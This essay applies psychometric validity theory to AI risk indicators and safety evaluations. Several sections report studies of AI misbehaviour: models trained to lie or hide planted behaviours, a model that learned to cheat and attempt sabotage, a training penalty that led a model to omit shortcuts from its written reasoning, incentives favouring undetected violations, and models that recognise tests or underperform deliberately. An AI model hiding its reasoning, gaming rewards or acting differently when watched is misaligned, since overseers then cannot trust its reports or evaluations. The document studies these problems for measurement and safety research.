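Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only about .68 on average, so ETHICS correlated more strongly with general capability than many capability benchmarks did with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. They warned of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. A company could train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise, and present this as progress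 on safety.

Even the choice of formula can make a safety measure correlate with capability. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy was .96 when they measured it with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, but .20 when they used a formula that isolates calibration error.

Ren and colleagues did not regard the WMDP benchmarks as open to this kind of misuse, because more capable models get worse safety scores. But a correlation of −.88 with capability is as much of a problem for discriminant evidence as one of .88. Ranking these models by lack of dangerous knowledge almost reverses their ranking by capability, so the test adds little information about which models have more dangerous knowledge than their general capability would suggest.

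### Taking out general capability

A partial correlation shows how much agreement between two measures remains once a third has been accounted for. Suppose two safety tests correlate at .60, which looks like reasonable convergent evidence, but each also correlates at .75 with general capability. If capability were the only thing connecting them, they would still correlate at .75 × .75 = .56. The partial correlation compares only the parts of the two scores that a straight-line prediction from capability leaves unexplained:

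$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}} = \frac{.60-.5625}{1-.5625} \approx .09$$

Here x and y are the safety tests and g is general capability. The numerator subtracts the part of the correlation between the tests that capability accounts for. The denominator rescales the result, because capability leaves only about 44 percent of the variation in each test unexplained. If the two tests had each correlated at only .20 with capability, the partial correlation would have been .58.

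With 26 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining correlation of .09 would run from about −.32 to .47, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Random error in the capability score also prevents the adjustment from removing all of capability's influence. In this example, correcting for a reliability of .94, which is very good by most standards, would reduce the remaining correlation to zero.

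Removing capability from a safety measure can also remove part of what the investigator wants to measure. A system needs medical knowledge to recognise a dangerous drug combination, and that knowledge makes users safer when it helps them avoid poisoning. Ren and colleagues accept that capability may bring such improvements, but argue that safety researchers should then work on other problems. This advice depends on the correlation between capability and safety persisting in later models.

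Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their correlations, and suggest doing so in future work. Some of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge is also expected. Freiesleben points out that the leading theory of human abilities implies a correlation, because both relate to a general factor. But the theory also treats reasoning as a distinct ability, so tests of reasoning should agree with one another more than with tests of knowledge. Desai and colleagues did not find this pattern.

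Benchmarks may still contain separate information when an analysis finds no separate factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. These four did not form their own factor. However, three factors drawn from the other benchmarks predicted scores on each of the four slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81 percent of the variation rather than 77 percent. This advantage reversed with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. Still, it suggests that 96 configurations may be too few to reveal a modest separate factor.

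Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are broad and that some safety concepts may be composites, like the Apgar score, whose parts don't need to correlate. Their results were fairly stable over time. When they repeated nine main comparisons separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, eight held in both groups. The ninth had the same direction but was less certain with half the models.

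### People, related models and years

A correlation describes differences among a particular set of cases. In many of the tables that Campbell and Fiske examined, the cases were people. Two pupils may share a teacher, but language models are often more closely related than that, because developers often build one model from another and different developers train on much of the same text. Lin warns against the extreme case, in which a researcher treats 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants.

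Suppose one developer's ten models average 60 on a test of honesty and 60 on a test of refusal, while another developer's ten models average 40 on both. Within each developer's set, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all twenty models, the tests will still correlate at .50. That correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two developers, one of which may just have put more effort into training for both tests.

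To allow for related models when estimating uncertainty, Desai and colleagues repeatedly drew whole model families at random, instead of single models, and recalculated the correlations each time. This gives more accurate confidence intervals, but it does not remove false agreement from the correlations. An investigator could look for false agreement by checking whether the tests also correlate within each family, if the families have enough members.

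Shared ancestry among models can also produce something that looks like an ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis by Burnham that found two main dimensions in benchmark scores. One was roughly general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models. Smaller dimensions may depend even more on which models are sampled. *BenchScope* (2026) found that only the two largest dimensions on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, reappeared in different subsets of models.

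Many risk indicators follow one quantity over time, so the cases are years. Here is an invented benchmark score next to the membership of a running club that has nothing to do with AI:

| Year | Benchmark score | Change | Club members | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 20 | |
| 2 | 18 | +8 | 26 | +6 |
| 3 | 30 | +12 | 32 | +6 |
| 4 | 38 | +8 | 36 | +4 |
| 5 | 50 | +12 | 40 | +4 |

The two series correlate at .99. Both are below average in the early years and above average in the late ones, which alone is enough to produce a very high correlation. The yearly changes correlate at exactly zero, because the club grew no faster in years when the score rose by 12 than in years when it rose by 8. If the club had shrunk steadily, the correlation would have been close to −1, even though the two series would still have been unconnected.

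Comparing models released in different years creates the same problem. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which inflates the correlations between tests. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the dominant factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the uncertainty range included no reduction.

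Removing the trend also has drawbacks. Zhu's adjustment removes genuine progress in newer models along with anything else that changed over the same period. If automation weakens oversight only after two years, comparing changes within the same year could miss the connection. Five years of data also give only four changes to compare. Comparing models or companies at a single date avoids the shared trend. For example, if an indicator of automation is meant to warn of weaker oversight, an investigator could check whether the companies with the highest readings this year also miss the most defects in review, after allowing for differences in how much work they produce.

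## Evidence from known groups, interventions and processes

An investigator who compares companies at a single date can study only the differences that already exist among them. If heavy automation and weak oversight always occur in the same companies, correlations cannot separate the two. Besides correlations between tests, Cronbach and Meehl described evidence from comparing groups that theory expects to differ, changing the thing being measured and checking whether the score changes too, and watching how people arrive at their answers.

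### Groups that should differ

Thurstone and Chave tested a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing the scores of church members with those of people who did not go to church. The groups' scores differed. Cronbach and Meehl write that finding no difference would have seriously challenged the scale.

Churchgoing is an imperfect sign of the attitude, since some people attend to please their parents and some believers stay at home. The two groups' scores should therefore overlap, and a scale that separated them perfectly would probably be measuring attendance. Similarly, older children should do better on an intelligence test, but an item that correlated .95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect, because age would account for about 90 percent of the variation in answers and leave little room for differences between children of the same age.

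Members of a known group may also share traits other than the construct. Psychologists derived one scale of a personality questionnaire from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone, students whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and professional actors later scored high on it too. Cronbach and Meehl counted these results as support for the scale because clinicians who knew it would have predicted them all, even though no simple description of behaviour covers both careless hunters and actors. But many of these people may also be unusually bold. It would help to test bold people who follow rules, such as mountain rescuers. If they scored as high as the hunters, the scale would look more like a measure of boldness.

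### Interventions and coaching

Existing groups differ in many ways, but an experimenter can try to change just one thing. People often remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones, and some psychologists thought the size of this effect showed how much a person's self-esteem was at stake. To test this, an experimenter can give instructions that make one task feel like a judgment on the person and another feel trivial. A larger effect for the first task would support the interpretation, while an equal effect for both would count against it.

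Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his maze test but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the maze test was the better measure of planning. His argument holds only if the operations damaged planning. If they had only made patients clumsier with a pencil, the same result would be evidence against the maze test.

Other interventions should not change the score. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on language models that had seemed to show human-like preferences in moral dilemmas. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of these preferences. The labels have no moral content, so the original answers were poor evidence of a stable moral preference.

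Coaching is an intervention that test-takers often arrange for themselves. The psychologist Harold Gulliksen argued that if coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their intellectual work in school, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if their schoolwork does not improve, the test has poor validity. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs a second measure that the coaching did not target.

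Suppose a company trains an AI system on practice problems and its score on a research benchmark rises from 40 to 70. An investigator could give the old and new versions to two similar groups of researchers working on problems unrelated to the practice problems. If the new version saves its researchers more time, the training probably improved research ability. If both versions save the same amount of time, the training has made the benchmark a worse measure of research ability.

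Safety tests raise the same problem. Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, used chat-like prompts to give safety training to a model that had developed a tendency to cheat and attempt sabotage. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. Anyone who relied on the chat tests would have overestimated the improvement.

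### Detectors tried on models trained to lie

No group of AI systems is known to have concealed dangerous goals acquired in ordinary training. However, researchers can create a known group by planting a property in models, and then test whether a detector finds it.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used this approach to test lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models, which between them had seven kinds of hidden behaviour. In one kind, for example, the model assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. In another, it deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English but performed normally in other languages. The researchers also asked each model control questions that it should answer honestly, such as whether it knew the user's hair colour, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising which models had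 received special training.

Four detectors were tested. Two were probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations as it processes text. The Apollo probe reads them during the answer itself, while the Did-You-Lie probe reads them when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector checks for a pattern in the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked afterwards. The fourth is another language model, which judges the original model's answer together with its written reasoning.

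For comparison, the researchers told ordinary models to lie about trivia. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores .50. The ranking columns give the chance that a random lie gets a more suspicious score than a random honest answer. All values are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking, prompted lies | Ranking, trained lies |
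|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | .85 | .52 | .91 | .75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | .81 | .65 | .87 | .75 |
| Unrelated questions | .85 | .50 | .93 | .62 |

The researchers had set these three detectors to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 percent on the control questions, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of .52 would mean that it caught only about 5 percent of the trained lies, and the Did-You-Lie probe's .65 would mean about 31 percent.

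The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four, so its readings contained some information about trained lies. Much of its failure came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary answers and which did not suit the new cases. Warnings from risk indicators also usually depend on a threshold, and a threshold may transfer to unfamiliar cases less well than a ranking does.

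To find out why performance fell, Cooney and colleagues reproduced the gender behaviour by instructing ordinary models instead of training them. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they work poorly on this kind of behaviour even without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored .85 on the instructed version, which suggests that the training had weakened it.

The language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at .82. But the researchers had kept only answers whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, so they had selected the known group by the same sign this detector uses. They acknowledge that this inflated its score.

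Small technical choices can also change the results greatly. The Apollo probe was reported in 2025 to catch at least 96 percent of lies with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the published code set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the hit rate to 73.2 percent. In 10,000 answers that included ten lies, the corrected probe would catch about seven lies and flag about a hundred honest answers.

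*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI investigator could identify behaviours planted in other models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right, and repeated each one 16 times.

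The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 percent with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. Success rates varied widely between behaviours. Using only conversation, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17.

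The researchers had refined their tools on 12 models, all with the weaker kind of training against confession. The tools' success rate averaged 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which combined the stronger training against confession with a behaviour planted through example conversations. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested only the easiest type would have been far too confident in the tools.

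Every model had a planted behaviour, so these results give hit rates but no false-alarm rate. An investigator with ten guesses may find something that sounds right even in an ordinary model. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent. Running the same investigation on models with nothing planted in them would show how often it finds a behaviour that isn't there.

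### Planted and natural properties

Churchgoers acquired their attitudes over years of ordinary life, whereas these models learned their secrets from a few thousand examples or tens of thousands of invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's internal representations. A property that develops by itself might change them more diffusely, so a detector that finds planted properties may miss it.

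The published hit rates could be too high for natural cases, but they could also be too low, because the AuditBench models were trained not to confess and a model with a natural fault might never receive such training. Nobody knows how large the error is.

A planted model may not have the property it is supposed to have. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued that their models had in some sense learned to lie, because they also gave false answers to questions outside the training data. But when Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had built, they found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The models might have learned only to produce certain answers in certain situations.

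The researchers looked for signs of the belief in their own models using tasks unlike the training examples. For instance, they asked a model that supposedly thought its user was female to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models behaved as if they held the belief on 60 percent of these tasks when built on the older of two base systems, and on 78 percent when built on the newer one. This is reasonable evidence, since even a perfectly consistent model could answer some of the questions without using the belief.

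Proving that a model believes something it denies is a kind of lie detection. Researchers can confirm a planted lie only if some method already exposes it, so the known group leaves out lies that no existing method can expose, and those lies may matter most.

Researchers who rely on planted models can respond by planting properties in many different ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and trusting a detector more if it works on all of them. They can also train models to defeat the detector, although Cooney and colleagues have not yet done this and doubt that outside testers can match the pressure of a leading company's training. An auditor who only needs to find harmful conduct may not have to determine what a model believes, so a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general could still be useful.

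Researchers can also study properties that nobody planted directly. Hubinger and colleagues taught a model about ways of cheating on programming tasks and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage the code for their study, which they had not taught it to do. Such a model is a better stand-in for a natural case than one trained to misbehave in exactly that way, so a detector's success on it would deserve more weight.

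For now, failures on models with planted secrets are more informative than successes. If a detector can't find a secret that researchers planted, we need a specific reason to trust it with secrets that arose some other way. Success shows that the detector works on at least one kind of case, but the drop in detection performance from prompted to trained lies shows that this may be weak evidence about other kinds.

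### How the answers are produced

Watching people take a test can change how we interpret their scores. If students find a mathematics test hard mainly because they misread the questions, a low score is weaker evidence of poor mathematics. Cronbach and Meehl describe a US Navy aptitude test on relative movement that one investigator found involved two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Two sailors with the same score could therefore have quite different weaknesses.

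Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer the same kind of evidence. If a system solves a research problem by working through it, its score is better evidence of research ability than if its reasoning mentions remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this text a boon for safety researchers, but examines whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. A student's workings raise the same doubt, since a student can copy the answer and invent the steps.

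Training can make the problem worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

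*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report on the model. The 61 percent refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared. Over the same period, features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions. Someone who monitored only the words would have seen a large improvement while the model's behavior apparently got worse.

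The figures are easier to compare with a round number. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start and 26 percent more in an equal period at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | about 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | about 459 |

On this assumption, the number of shortcuts mentioned falls by about 10 percent, much less than the number of words. The model would have been omitting more shortcuts and writing less about those it did mention.

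The wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run was small and was not part of any released model.

### How optimisation breaks an indicator

The written reasoning had been a useful sign of shortcuts partly because training did not reward the model for omitting them. Once training also penalized reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, a model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, so the reasoning no longer indicated shortcuts as it had before.

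The same thing can happen to any count of detected violations. If V is the number of violations and p is the share that a monitor detects, the number of detections is

$$D = pV$$

Suppose a system commits 100 violations and the monitor detects half of them, or 50. After more training, the system commits 150 violations and the monitor detects a fifth of them, or 30. Detected violations have fallen by 40 percent, although actual violations have risen by 50 percent. The number of detected violations is a good guide to the actual number only while the detection rate stays about the same, and training that penalises detected violations can lower the detection rate as well as the actual number.

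Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives behind this. An agent receives a reward for completing a task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. For example, if breaking the rule adds 2 points of expected reward and the penalty is 10 points, training will favour breaking it whenever the chance of detection is below 20 percent. Baum argues that further training can also make the agent better at avoiding detection, and therefore less safe. Improving the monitor helps but does not remove the incentive.

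In Gulliksen's terms, the penalty coached the model on the test. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Keeping an indicator out of training preserves more of its meaning, but a company that produces several candidate models and releases the one with the best reading still favours models that look better than they are. Choosing among ten candidates has a much weaker effect than training against the indicator for thousands of steps.

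When there is no outcome data, an AI risk indicator can stop tracking risk without anyone noticing. Its readings may improve, and people may take this to mean that risk has fallen.

### Systems that recognise a test

Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which people took a personality test twice, once instructed to tell the truth and once to make themselves look good to an employer. If the scores change a lot, they are limited as evidence of a person's typical behaviour. An AI system that recognises a test may behave as if it had received the second instruction.

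The effect on a score depends on how often the system recognises the test and how much its conduct then changes. Suppose a system acts improperly in 10 percent of real tasks and of tests it does not recognise, but in only 1 percent of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the measured rate will be

$$.80 \times 1\% + .20 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

If a later version recognises 95 percent, the measured rate will nearly halve, to about 1.5 percent, even though conduct in real tasks hasn't changed.

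A test can sometimes still work when the system recognises that it is being tested. People know when they are sitting a mathematics exam, but the exam still measures their mathematical ability because most of them try their best. A test of research ability could likewise still work, provided that the system doesn't deliberately do badly. A test of how a system usually behaves is more vulnerable, since knowing about the test may change the behaviour being measured. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes both recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

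Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model might also recognise that someone was testing a lie detector and behave differently from how it would in actual use. The detector's hit rate in the trial would then not carry over to actual use. In discussing whether deception could have distorted its findings, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) considers both trials on models with planted properties and the model's ability to reason about evaluation.

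An investigator can adapt the older experiment by varying how much a task looks like a test while keeping the task the same. If the system's behaviour changes with the appearance, the original score partly measured whether the system recognised the test. If the behaviour stays the same, the score gains some support, but only if the disguised version really was harder to recognise. Showing this requires measuring recognition, and if the investigator does that by asking the system, its answer is open to the same doubt as the original score.

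## Interpretive arguments and validity arguments

An investigator could collect correlations, group comparisons and experiments indefinitely, because almost any study provides some evidence about what a score means. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that psychometricians had plenty of advice on how to carry out each kind of study but very little on which studies a particular test needed. Kane compared them to the pilot in an old joke, who has lost the radio and compass but reports making excellent time because of a strong tail wind.

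Testers who have no guide to which evidence they need tend to choose the easiest studies, so weak programmes of validation produce miscellaneous correlations. Kane thought that looking for rival explanations was necessary but would not solve this problem, because the possible rivals are endless and the investigator may just answer the most vocal critic. Kane's remedy is to write down the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, and use it to decide what evidence to collect.

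The interpretive argument is the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision, including each inference and the assumptions behind it. The validity argument evaluates that reasoning, using the evidence for and against each step. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, renamed the interpretive argument the "interpretation/use argument" to give more weight to what people do with scores. In both versions, as in the *Standards*, investigators validate an interpretation or use of scores, not the test itself.

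### The algebra placement test

Kane's main example is a college that offers calculus and a remedial algebra course. New students take an algebra test. Those who reach a cutoff score go straight into calculus, and the others take the remedial course first. Kane sketches the argument for this system in three assumptions:

1. Students need certain algebra skills to succeed in calculus.
2. The test measures those skills reliably and without much systematic error.
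3. The cutoff is in the right place, so that students above it have enough algebra for calculus and students below it do not.

If all three are true, the test identifies students who are likely to struggle. Using it to decide who should take the remedial course requires two more assumptions, which are easy to miss. Students who take the course must do better in calculus than they would have without it, and students above the cutoff must have little to gain from it, since otherwise they should take it too.

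Some invented pass rates in calculus show how much depends on these assumptions:

| | Low scorers, straight to calculus | Low scorers, after remedial course | High scorers, straight to calculus | High scorers, after remedial course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The course helps only low scorers | 30% | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| The course helps nobody | 30% | 30% | 65% | 65% |
| The course helps everyone | 30% | 55% | 65% | 90% |

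The test predicts success equally well in all three cases. Among students who go straight to calculus, 65 percent of high scorers pass, compared with 30 percent of low scorers. But the placement system makes sense only in the first case. In the second, it wastes the low scorers' time. In the third, the college should consider giving everyone the remedial course, which would make the test unnecessary. To find out which case applies, the college would have to send some low scorers straight to calculus and some high scorers to the remedial course, preferably at random.

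Even a good predictive record would not be enough to justify the placement system. The college also assumes that redesigning the calculus course to suit students with different preparation would not work better, and that preventing failures is worth the cost of a second course. These assumptions are partly value judgments, and Kane includes them in the interpretive argument because the decision depends on them.

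### Five inferences

Kane's later work divides the argument into standard steps. In the algebra example, they might look like this:

| Inference | What it concludes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | These written answers deserve a score of 40 | Sound marking rules that markers apply accurately and without bias |
| Generalization | The student would score about 40 with other questions, on another day or with another marker | Studies of how much scores vary when these conditions change |
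| Extrapolation | The student can use this much algebra outside the test | Analysis of the algebra that calculus problems require, and comparisons with students' work on them |
| Explanation | The student scores 40 because of a partial grasp of algebraic concepts | Support for a theory of how students solve problems, and tests of rival explanations |
| Decision | The student should take the remedial course | Evidence about the consequences and costs of each option, and a defence of the values involved |

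The names vary. Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, call evaluation "scoring", explanation "theory-based interpretation" and decision "implications".

People often generalize without noticing. Kane notes that a college will report that "John got a 60 on the placement test" without mentioning that John took it on May 6 in auditorium B or that Professor Jones marked it. Leaving out these details implies that they made no difference. Extrapolation usually needs more support than generalization, because behaviour outside the test may differ in important ways from behaviour on it. A student who can pick the right answer from four options may not know when to use the same technique in a long calculus problem.

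The steps follow a model of practical argument by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In Toulmin's terms, someone starts from data and makes a claim. A warrant is the general rule that allows the step from one to the other, and backing is the evidence for that rule. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the rule would not apply. For example:

- **Data:** this student scored 40, and the cutoff is 60.
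- **Warrant:** students who score below 60 usually lack algebra that they need for calculus.
- **Backing:** most earlier students with such scores failed calculus.
- **Claim:** this student is probably not ready for calculus.
- **Rebuttal:** unless the student was ill that day, or could not hear the instructions.

In Toulmin's model, the word "probably" is a qualifier, which shows how strongly the warrant supports the claim. A rebuttal of this kind can defeat the conclusion about one student and leave the general rule intact.

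A failure early in the argument does more damage than a later one because the later steps depend on it. If the algebra test turns out to require unusually good reading, that casts doubt on the conclusion about algebra skill and on everything that follows from it. If instead the calculus teacher covers the necessary algebra in class, low scorers may still do well in calculus. The test would then be a poor guide to readiness, but it could still measure algebra skill accurately.

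### Checking the weakest assumption first

Kane advises investigators to spend most of their effort on the assumptions they have most reason to doubt. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an argument has four steps, all of which must hold, and that the investigator considers three of them 95 percent likely to hold and the fourth 50 percent likely. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a probability of

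$$.95 \times .95 \times .95 \times .50 \approx .43$$

Evidence that raises the probability of one of the strong steps to 99 percent will raise the total only to about 45 percent, while raising the weak step to 70 percent will bring the total to 60 percent. Investigators can rarely put such numbers on their assumptions, but a chain of this kind can never be more probable than its weakest step, however much evidence they collect for the others.

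In the algebra example, hardly anyone doubts that calculus requires algebra, so another study of that assumption would add little. The cutoff deserves more attention because it depends on how scores relate to success in each course, how bad each kind of mistake is, and how many places each course has.

Checking an assumption always introduces new ones, so an investigator who insisted on checking them all would never finish. Kane answers that scientists take some things for granted unless they have a specific reason to doubt them. A psychologist who measures reaction times with an electronic timer may wonder whether the timer is faulty, but will not question the physics behind it. Validation can stop when no seriously doubtful assumption remains, though a new challenge can reopen it at any time.

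This way of stopping suits established fields better than new ones. The psychologist can rely on the timer because generations of physicists and engineers have tested the principles behind it. When a measure and the theory around it are both new, researchers can take much less for granted.

Judging each inference separately can also show which ones the evidence supports well and which it doesn't. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026) examines a checklist for surgical staff who prepare a robot for an operation. Clear yes-or-no items support the scoring, and agreement between independent raters supports generalization. Extrapolation to real operations has partial support, because the staff worked with a functioning robot and their scores agreed modestly with an established measure of robotic skill. The decision step has the least support,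 and the study concludes that the checklist is good enough for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them.

### Observable attributes and theoretical constructs

Not every interpretation needs all five inferences. Kane distinguishes observable attributes from theoretical constructs. An observable attribute is how well someone would perform, on average, across a defined range of tasks or situations, such as algebra problems of a stated kind. An investigator could in principle observe any part of that range, though nobody observes all of it. A theoretical construct, such as anxiety, gets its meaning from a theory that explains what people do.

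For an observable attribute, the investigator has to define the range of tasks and then support the inferences of evaluation, generalization and extrapolation. For a theoretical construct, the investigator also has to support an explanation, which requires evidence for the theory. Kane's approach therefore needs a nomological network only when an interpretation makes a theoretical claim, and Kane does not consider other interpretations inferior for lacking one.

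Kane's rule is that more ambitious claims need more support. For instance, a test that asks questions about short passages could be a measure of:

- skill at answering questions about passages
- reading comprehension in general
- verbal aptitude
- intelligence

Each claim goes further than the one before. The first requires little beyond fair marking and consistent results. The second requires evidence that high scorers also understand newspapers and instruction manuals. The last two require a theory of mental abilities. Kane says the narrowest interpretation is likely to be the most solid, though perhaps the least interesting.

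Test developers can therefore make an interpretation easier to defend by claiming less. This is a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it makes a risk indicator less useful as a warning. If developers present an indicator only as an average score on a set of tasks, their interpretation is easy to defend but gives people no reason to act.

### Support for an interpretation and support for a use

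Kane (2013) stated that support for an interpretation does not validate a use based on it, and that rejecting a use does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek (2015) goes further, arguing that "validity" should cover only the meaning of scores and that whether to use them is a matter of "justification".

Cizek gives the example of a biology exam at the end of a high school course. Experts can compare the exam with the curriculum to find out whether scores reflect knowledge of biology. Even a perfect match would not show that the school should refuse diplomas to students who fail. If the diploma rule persuaded more students to stay in school, that would support the rule, but it would not be evidence that the exam measures biology. Cizek also cites William Mehrens's example of a man with a high reading on the PSA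 blood test for prostate cancer. The accuracy of the reading as an indicator of cancer is a separate issue from the consequences of any treatment.

Cizek lists four sources of evidence for justifying a use: its consequences, its costs, the alternatives to testing, and fairness. The list overlaps considerably with the hidden assumptions in Kane's algebra example, such as the assumption that placement is better than a redesigned calculus course. Cizek and Kane would have the college examine the same things, but they disagree about whether to call the result one verdict or two.

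Shepard defends the definition in the *Standards*, which treats interpretation and use as a single idea. She also argues that testers have taught policy-makers and courts to expect validity to cover a test's purpose, and cannot now give the word a narrower technical meaning. In 1971, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that had used general intelligence tests to select workers for better jobs, because the tests had to measure fitness for the job.

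Using a test can also change what its scores mean. Cizek describes an experiment, borrowed from Robert Guion, that timed men and women as they packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line was too close for people with longer arms to move quickly, so more of the men failed. The failures showed that "packing speed" partly measured arm length. Cizek accepts that results can correct an interpretation in this way but considers such cases rare. They may be more common when the people or systems being tested can adapt, because training against an indicator can stop it from measuring what it used to.

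For a risk indicator, it seems best to judge the interpretation of the score separately from the proposed response to it, whatever the two judgments are called. Someone may accept that a score measures a dangerous capability but reject the proposed response as useless, or doubt the score but still think a precaution is worthwhile.

### When a doubtful warning justifies action

Doctors often have to act before they are sure of a diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how they may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before giving chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the decision threshold to medicine in 1975.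 The threshold is the probability of disease at which acting and waiting are equally good.

Here is an invented illustration for a warning. A needless response costs 1, a missed event costs 20, and a response in time prevents all the harm, so that the total cost in that case is 0. If p is the probability of the event, responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 and waiting has an expected cost of p × 20. Responding is better when

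$$1-p < 20p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

(If responding also incurs a loss of 1 when the event was coming, the threshold is 1/20, or exactly 5 percent.) At the 1/21 threshold, 20 out of 21 responses will be needless, but they are still worth making because the event they occasionally prevent is so harmful.

If the loss from a needless response is 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 10/30, or about 33 percent. The same evidence may therefore be strong enough to justify an extra inspection but far too weak to justify a long shutdown.

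How strong does the evidence have to be? Suppose that, before anyone looks at the indicator, the event has a probability of 2 percent, which is odds of 2 to 98. A high reading multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if the event is coming than if it is not:

$$\text{odds after the reading} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before}$$

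The less burdensome response is justified once the odds of the event exceed 1 to 20, which requires a likelihood ratio above about 2.5. The more burdensome response requires odds of 1 to 2, and so a ratio of about 25. A reading five times as probable before the event as at other times would justify only the first.

The illustration also relies on the response working, just as the placement test relies on the remedial course. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a more general formula that allows for this:

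$$t = \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}-C_{TP}-C_{TN}}$$

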